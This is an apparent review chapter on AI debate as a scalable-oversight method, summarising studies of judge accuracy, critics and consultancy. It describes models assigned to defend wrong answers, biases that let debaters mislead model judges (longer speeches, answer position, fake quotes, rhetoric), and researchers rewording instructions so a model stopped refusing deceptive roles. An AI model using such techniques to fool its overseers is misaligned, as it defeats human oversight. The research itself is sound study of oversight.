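To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of their debates, compared with 50% when the ratings are equal. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, so the ratings can be calculated without knowing which answer is correct. Each pair debates every question twice, swapping answers, so that neither benefits from having the easier side.

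The tournament had 20 debaters, made from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They differed in how many drafts they wrote and in whether they revised a speech after reading criticism from another model. Each played four opponents on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. These are some of the results:

| Debater | Opponent | Debater's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
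| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 77.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | Claude 2.1, 1 draft | 42.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 1 draft | Claude 2.1, 1 draft | 58.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts | Claude 2.1, 16 drafts | 53.5% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 drafts and criticism | GPT-4-Turbo, 1 draft | 55.4% |

The choice of model affected persuasiveness most, and the three most persuasive debaters all used GPT-4-Turbo. Picking the best of 16 drafts made GPT-3.5-Turbo far more persuasive, but still less persuasive than Claude 2.1 with a single draft. Extra drafts and criticism could, however, lift Claude 2.1 above GPT-4-Turbo. Picking the best of many drafts worked better than revising after criticism, though for GPT-4-Turbo the gains levelled off after 16 drafts.

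### Persuasion and truth

The researchers also gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate each other, judge accuracy depends only on the difference between these two ratings, so higher ratings do not automatically make judges more accurate. If a model is rated 200 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then by the formula the honest copy wins 76% of the time, and judge accuracy is 76%. If more drafts raise the ratings to 300 and 50, accuracy rises to 81%. If they raise them to 300 and 150, accuracy falls to 70%, even though both copies have become more persuasive.

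In the tournament, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when it defended the right answer. The researchers then had copies of each model debate each other on 400 new questions, and found a strong correlation between persuasiveness and judge accuracy. Irving and colleagues' central claim predicts this result, which Anthropic had looked for in its one-speech debates but not clearly found.

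Consultants, by contrast, lowered judge accuracy when they wrote more drafts, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that honesty training had already made the models good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, so they had more room to improve at lying. For example, if an honest consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time and a lying one 40%, the judge is right in 90% of honest sessions and 60% of dishonest ones, or 75% overall when the two are equally common. If more drafts raise the success rates to 95% and 60%, accuracy drops to 67.5%.

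The upward trend in debate also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo had chosen the drafts. When GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, chose the drafts and GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge, the trend was weaker and judge accuracy was lower. Some of the benefit of extra drafts therefore depended on choosing them to suit the judge.

The trend also mixes persuasiveness with basic competence. Weaker debaters invented more quotes and repeated themselves more often, while stronger ones used longer, verified quotes. Much of the rise in ratings may come from learning to quote properly, which favours the side that the story supports. Once every debater quotes properly, further gains might come from subtler ways of misleading the judge, and these experiments don't show whether honest debaters would keep their lead.

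Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. The researchers showed them debates by Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts (rating 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 (rating −60), and accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The two weak debaters produced very similar results, although their ratings differed by 139 points, twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and the best GPT-4-Turbo debater. Model judges and people evidently find different things persuasive, so a rating from one is only a rough guide to the other.

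### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the format to see which ones mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. Without quotes, the judge was less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because liars could make things up more easily. The researchers doubt the method would work at all without some kind of verified evidence, since a liar could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true.

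More surprisingly, the judge did best when the debaters could present only quotes, without arguments. The arguments helped the liars more than the honest debaters. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them easier to read and because real uses of debate would include them.

This casts some doubt on the idea that debate had to wait for models that could argue. On these questions, a contest between two models selecting passages, much like the one Perez and colleagues built in 2019, would have helped this judge more than the full debate did. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that quotes helped people and arguments did not. The 2024 study did not try quotes alone with human judges, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotes. An argument can still matter when it tells the judge how to read a quote, as it did with the conversation at dinner.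 A model must also understand a long story to choose a revealing passage from it. The study is therefore clearer evidence that debate needed models able to understand the text than that it needed models able to argue about it.

Longer debates did not improve accuracy either. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy stayed about the same from one round to six, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo it dropped noticeably after the second. Consultancy improved with more rounds, possibly because the judge became less trusting as it asked more questions. The researchers chose three rounds because that is the fewest that let a debater make a case, hear it attacked and defend it. But the best results came after one or two rounds, so most of the benefit probably came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange that followed.

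Human judges gained nothing from asking questions during a debate, and a model judge that asked questions became less accurate. The debaters may have been too weak to use what the questions revealed, or three rounds may have been too few.

### Confidence and bias

Human judges gave their confidence in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 95%, and could not answer 50%. At first, the researchers showed them a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges concluded that they should always be as confident as possible. The researchers dropped the score and had everyone practise with an online calibration game instead.

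Judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. In debates they were right more often than they expected, so their confidence is useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident on about 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. The NYU judges had been overconfident at the top of the scale, but they could report 99% confidence, which these judges could not.

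Combining several people's verdicts on a question, with more weight given to the more confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to as much as 98%. Each judge read a newly generated debate on the question, so combining verdicts also averaged out the debaters' unlucky choices of quotes.

Model judges were overconfident in every format, and had other biases that a debater could exploit:

- They preferred longer arguments. When the researchers ran a tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, ratings rose with length. This is why the main experiment rejected speeches outside a range of 70 to 150 words.
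- They favoured an answer because of its position. Swapping answers A and B could change the verdict even though the arguments stayed the same, especially with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained over 98% confident after reversing its verdict in this way. The researchers had model judges read every debate in both orders and averaged the results.
- They believed fake quotes. With the first version of the instructions, relabelling a debater's verified quotes as unverified made almost no difference to the judge. After the researchers made the instructions stricter, accuracy fell when they relabelled the honest side's quotes and rose when they relabelled the liar's.

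These fixes work only against biases that someone has noticed. A persuasiveness rating counts a win the same whether the debater had better evidence or exploited a quirk of the judge.

### What had changed since 2023

In the 2023 study, people judged GPT-4's debates no more accurately than its consultancies. By early 2024, the same kind of question gave debate a 10-point lead. It is tempting to credit better models, but much else had changed as well:

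| | GPT-4 sessions at NYU | Main experiment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Drafts of each speech | 1 | 16 |
| Instructions | Rules and two example sessions | Private planning and advice for each round, tuned in tournaments |
| Quotes | Verified, up to 250 characters per debater's speech | Labelled verified or unverified, limited only by the length of the speech |
| Rounds of debate | Until the judge stopped, 3.8 on average | 3 |
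| Judges | Students and researchers | Selected online workers |
| Judge accuracy, debate | 78% | 88% |
| Judge accuracy, consultancy | 80% | 78% |

Michael and colleagues also had verified quotes, but their GPT-4 debaters made little use of them. The later instructions told debaters to list possible quotes before writing and to keep introducing new ones.

The first of Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments, in November 2023, helps to separate the effects of these changes. It used GPT-4-32k, the model in the NYU sessions, with one draft per speech. On 32 questions and 567 judgements, debate still beat consultancy, and judges who read finished debates were right at least 86% of the time. Debate could therefore win without GPT-4-Turbo or sixteen drafts. The different result at NYU could instead be due to the instructions, the format, the questions or the judges, or to chance, given the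 small number of GPT-4 sessions there.

Instructions probably explain part of the difference. Adding the private scratchpad significantly raised the ratings of both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. If so, GPT-4 was already capable of useful debates in 2023, but researchers didn't yet know how to elicit them. Capability still mattered in the 2024 experiments, where GPT-3.5-Turbo debated poorly even with sixteen drafts.

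### A rerun for $60

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the experiment with little computing power. Fleming ran the researchers' published code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and a single draft per speech. It took about four hours and cost around $60. There were 40 questions in each condition:

| Condition | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 16 of 40 | 40% |
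| Consultancy, right answer | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Consultancy, wrong answer | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| Debate | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 34 of 40 | 85% |

The report gives the average for consultancy as 57.5%, but this is an arithmetic error, as the judge was right in 52 of 80 sessions, or 65%. Accuracy with debate is still 17.5 points higher, and almost as high as when the judge can read the story. The two consultancy rows also show that this judge usually sided with a lone expert, accepting nearly every right answer but also about two thirds of the wrong ones.

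The rerun supports the conclusion that debate can beat consultancy even without sixteen drafts. But it used so few questions that debate's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to about 30, and the small drop when the judge asked questions may be noise. Fleming had hoped to use a model without honesty training, to see whether debate still works when debaters are more willing to lie, but could not get the modified code to work in time. The rerun therefore shares its code, source of questions and honesty-trained debaters with the original, and would repeat any mistakes they introduced. It also used only one level of persuasiveness, so it did not test whether more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts.

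## Debates in which the judge sees everything the debaters see

The positive results with language models had come mainly from debates about a hidden text, where a single verified quote could settle the question. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising a very capable system will have a tool that verifies evidence for them.

When the gap is in ability, the judge has nothing comparable to rely on. One of their sample questions asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages, at 8 pages every 20 minutes. A debater might argue that 120 pages is 15 lots of 8, which takes 300 minutes, or five hours. No software checks that step for the judge. The argument hardly helps a judge who can already divide 120 by 8, and one who can't has to take it on trust. Debate can therefore help only with steps that the judge would not have found alone but can check once someone points them out.

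A debate can also lead a judge away from a right answer. Suppose a judge working alone answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If debates lead the judge to correct half of the 30 mistakes but abandon a fifth of the 70 right answers, the judge gains 15 right answers and loses 14, ending with 71.

### Nine kinds of question

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared debates with and without hidden texts. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each question to two possible answers:

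| Set | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA, extractive version | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems, with short programs as answers | Nothing |
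| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. They wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

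Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. Against direct answering, the result depended on whether a text was hidden and on the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, text-only questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
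| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and there debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Only one of the two informative judges improved, and the improvement's p-value of 0.037 is not very convincing because the researchers tested four judges. Even on the tasks where the text was hidden from judges during debates, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

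Several changes to the debates did little to improve the judges' accuracy. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Choosing from four drafts raised the debaters' persuasiveness ratings but not the judges' accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either had no effect or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments. When a text was hidden from the judges, more persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. When nothing was hidden, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness or in how accurately judges decided their debates.

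The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, all on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Twelve were logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the liar's argument, but the judge didn't take this into account. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA. Six of those mistakes involved ambiguous questions that the liar had interpreted in its own favor, and two more came from poor arguments by the honest debater.

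### When the model picks its side

A deployed model would more often mislead people because it was mistaken than because someone had assigned it a wrong answer. To study this, Kenton and colleagues sorted their existing sessions by the answer the expert model gave when asked directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant had defended that answer. For open debate, they called the debater who defended that answer the protagonist, and its opponent defended the other. The model's direct answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images.

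In open consultancy, judges accepted the model's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer of the right answers but far fewer of the wrong ones.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because a judge who simply believes an expert that is usually right will score well. When a text was hidden, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate.

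A judge's value for training depends on whether right answers earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 77%. Now suppose an opponent reduces acceptance to 80% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. Accuracy falls slightly, to 75%, but the model now has a reason to prefer right answers, which it lacked before, because the judge rewards them considerably more often than wrong ones.

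Mistakes that a model believes may be especially hard to catch. Judges rejected fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them, probably because the questions that a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. In open debate, when one debater chooses a wrong answer, its opponent has to argue for a right answer that the same model would have rejected. Judges still benefited, but only because the experimenters had assigned the right answer to the opponent. If both debaters could choose freely, they might make the same mistake, but this study did not test that.

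### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate partly because nobody had trained their judges to judge debates. Language models are trained a lot on answering questions and probably very little on judging debates, which gives direct answering an advantage. They suggested that a little training in judging might change the result.

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports a test of this idea. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and nothing was hidden. Each offered the right answer and the wrong one that another model had found most plausible. The judges learned from 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, other copies learned from the same 500 questions without debates. This is how accurate they were on 1,000 new questions:

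| Trained judge | No debate | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of 4 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 79.8% after the same training without debates. Debate therefore raised GPT-4o mini to about GPT-4o's level and closed a little over half of the gap for GPT-3.5. Debate did not help untrained judges.

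The result supports the suspicion that experiments with untrained judges understate what debate can do, but the judge didn't improve when the training debates came from a mixture of stronger and weaker debaters, presumably because it learned to ignore the debates. The experiment also lacked a comparison with consultancy or with two explanations that never respond to each other. The trained judge may simply have learned how GPT-4o sounds when it defends an answer it believes, and that cue could disappear if the debater were better at lying.

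### Non-programmers judging code

In 2024, a team at NYU tried to create a much larger gap in ability by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had invented the other. For example, one function counts how many sentences in a text begin with the word "I", and the judge had to decide whether it returns 0 or 1 for "Hello world". The judges could question the models and search the web.

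The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo argued about easy programs and argued poorly for wrong answers. One consultant defended the answer 1 for "Hello world" by appealing to the function's "metaphorical" meaning. A debater in another session admitted that its own answer was implausible. One judge worked through a program by hand without needing help.

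The second pilot used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help if the instructions hinted at deception, so the team removed every explicit request to mislead. To make the lies more concrete, they gave the dishonest side a doctored record of what the program did at each step. This helped little, and now models on both sides made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5.

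The team dropped the project in this form but did not count it as evidence against debate. Judges did well in consultancy. A lone liar could rarely fool even a non-programmer, so adding an opponent could help the judge only a little. A valid test would have needed questions easy enough for the models to answer reliably, yet hard enough for a lie to fool the judge. The team found no such questions for the models of early 2024. They thought that models without honesty training, or models trained to argue for wrong answers, might make the experiment possible.

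### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues used a format that doesn't need a skilled liar. A proposer writes an answer and defends it. A critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees with the answer and gives its reasons. The judge then labels the answer right or wrong. Open consultancy is the same format without the critic.

The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests or a hidden solution determined whether each answer was right.

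They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for its two verdicts, "right" and "wrong". A verdict's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that are correct and the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. If three quarters of the answers are right, a judge who calls every answer right is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100.

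The table shows how much debate improved on open consultancy. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, and show how often the judge had done its own checking:

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
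| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The results for the other two pairings don't rule out a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often.

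The difference in problem-solving ability between debaters and judge does not explain which pairings benefited from debate. Debate helped a lot with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved only 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, but did not help at all with Qwen3.5-35B, which had a 13-point lead. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that was not enough to make debate help.

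Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that were both met in the successful pairings and both missing in the others:

1. The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the question and the proposed answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this.
2. The judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check, and does not merely summarise it as one side's testimony.

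### An objection the judge can use

Elasky and colleagues published a debate that shows how this works. The problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was smaller than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. With three nodes, the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size 1 each, so the smallest total is 5. The program would still accept a request for a total of 3.

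Without the critic, the judge ran the program on the sample inputs and a trivial case, then approved it. None of these checks tested the faulty rule, though they looked thorough. With the critic, the judge learned about the lower bound and the case n = 3, s = 3, verified both, and rejected the program without having to solve the original problem.

In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The code had no such case and would have printed 4, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. As in Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles, a debater made the right argument and the judge did not use it.

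Kenton and colleagues found that weak judges did no better when they reasoned step by step, but the successful judges in the 2026 study nearly always did their own checking. A judge's reasoning may help only when the judge can reason correctly and focuses on the point in dispute.

A useful objection also has to help the judge tell whether the answer is right. In pilot debates on mathematics, the models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a faulty step was weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Elasky and colleagues therefore plan to grade solutions point by point.

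### One critique does most of the work

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposed answer and that statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The experiment did not test whether later rounds would be useful in training.

The researchers then took the programming debates by Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge. They used either the original 35B judge or a second copy of the 122B model, each with two sets of instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. The simpler version left that out. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores, out of 100:

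| Judge | Instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

The score stays near 84 with a critic, whichever judge and instructions are used, but varies by up to 16 points without one. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore shrinks from 14 points to 7 with simpler instructions, and to 2 or 3 with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues consider 7 points the more reliable estimate for the original pairing, because the first set of instructions had lowered the 35B judge's score when there was no critic.

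The steady score also suggests a limit to how much these debates helped. In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so the critic helped weak judges do about as well as it did, but not much better.

A second expert was no substitute for a critic. When two independent consultants each wrote and defended an answer, the 35B judge did not improve significantly over ordinary consultancy, and the 4B judge did worse.

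### Capable enough for a particular judge

These results suggest that debate needs more than a model that can write coherent arguments and solve more problems than the judge. To be useful as a critic, the model must also recognise errors that the judge misses but can confirm once they are pointed out. The same model can meet this requirement with one judge and fail it with another. Qwen3.5-122B was very useful to the 35B judge but only slightly useful to a judge that was a copy of itself.

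A very large gap can be a problem too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B:

| Method | Judge accuracy, average |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Arguments from two experts who never respond to each other | 57.0% |
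| Experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger expert (no judge) | 64.6% |

Accuracy was 30 points higher with debate than without it, but the two figures measure different tasks. Without debate, the judge had to choose among all the options. In a debate, it heard only two answers, one of which was always right, so a random choice would have been right 50% of the time. These judges learned from the debaters which two answers to consider, but on average could not tell which one was right.

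Jiang and colleagues prefer the fourth method, in which the experts look for exactly where they disagree and may change their minds. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. This amounts to trusting the experts, whom Jiang and colleagues assume to be broadly honest. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than their method.

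Carro and colleagues tested newer judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating claims about little-known technologies. Most of the AI judges got at least 84% of the questions right before the debate, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five commercial models to improve significantly, from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not quite significant. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People improved after debates from the same set, so weak models may be poor stand-ins for human judges.

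Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task. Developers would measure how well the critic and the judge each recognise wrong answers, then run some short debates and read them to see whether the judge checks the objections. The study covered only five pairings, so the link between these conditions and successful debate is still a hypothesis. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the study cannot show how much each contributes. Problems with known answers are also hardest to find for the tasks that most need scalable oversight, such as judging research plans. And because the researchers never asked a critic to deceive the judge, passing this test shows that a critic can find errors, but not that it would report them if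 it had a reason to hide them.

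## The judge: planted errors, misleading answers and prior beliefs

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the effect. In the shortest form of debate, an answer followed by one critique, the judge has to decide whether the critique is right without hearing a reply. Even a strong critic is little help to a judge who dismisses real objections or accepts invented ones. In the 2023 study at NYU, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in over a third of the debates they got wrong.

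### Help with finding flaws

OpenAI had tested help of this kind before models could hold a useful debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written examples to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In a typical example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game.

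The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with this help found about 50% more flaws. When the model had also written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

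A longer list of flaws could simply mean that people were accepting false criticisms. To check this, the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. The writers then looked at what other people had found:

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
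| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques therefore helped people find more real flaws without making their lists noticeably less accurate. Even with this help, people missed the planted flaw more than half the time, in a task that took about ten minutes at most. The model was also meant to help, and the experiment included no critic meant to deceive. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

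### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

The researchers compared five models of increasing ability. People found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. The better models' flaws were harder to find, but these models were also better at criticising their own work. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to write useful critiques on realistic tasks, which would mean around 2022.

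A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, then picked the better one in two different ways:

1. To test recognition, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw.
2. To test explanation, they had the model criticise both answers. A person rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one.

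If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect something about them that its critiques leave out. The first method did better on summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and reading-exam questions. Some of the gap for summaries may be harmless. For instance, a model might recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes without detecting any particular mistake.

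The gap matters for debate because a judge can use only what the debaters put into words. Elasky and colleagues propose, as one condition, that the critic should be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This tests recognition, so a critic could meet the condition and still be unable to show the judge what is wrong with an answer.

### Invented flaws

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to review computer code. Most of its training examples came from the following procedure:

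1. A paid programmer adds a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. The programmer checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The programmer rates several critiques of the code, knowing about at least one real bug.
4. The researchers train the critic by RLHF to write critiques that earn high ratings.

The critic caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Its training had reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

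A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include both the real one and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and using a formula to choose one, giving more or less credit for each extra problem listed. They did not know which balance would be best for the people relying on the critiques. Programmers working with the critic often deleted its comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

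The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. These answers also had no planted errors, so some reviewers may have believed critiques describing faults that were not there.

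A judge can invent flaws too. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, and it passed all ten tests. The judge still rejected it, claiming that it would mishandle the value −1, although the line just above the supposed bug ruled out that case. The judge then gave two different outputs for the same example, both wrong. This was one reason the researchers tried simpler instructions than the original ones, which had told the judge to construct its own counterexample.

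### Rhetoric that helps either side

A debater can also sway a judge without making anything up. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. Two models accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty, and had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a particular bias. Some versions used early information as an anchor, some were longer, some used professional jargon and some contained logical fallacies. The researchers used each technique sometimes for the side with the right suspect and sometimes for the side with the wrong one.

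On average, the rhetorical techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), compared with a debate in which neither side did. Switching the techniques from one side to the other would therefore change the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so preferring them was partly justified.

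Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. Ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect, but debate training would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way. The study used only four stories. It also did not include consultancy, so it cannot show whether an opponent makes this kind of rhetoric less effective.

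### Judges who already have an opinion

The early studies used fictional stories, so judges had no prior opinions on questions such as why Pashkov sells small arms in *The Cool War*. People often do have opinions on real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics.

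The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. They said whether the claim was true before and after the session. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

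| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's abstract gives debate's benefit as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. They differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant (p = 0.2).

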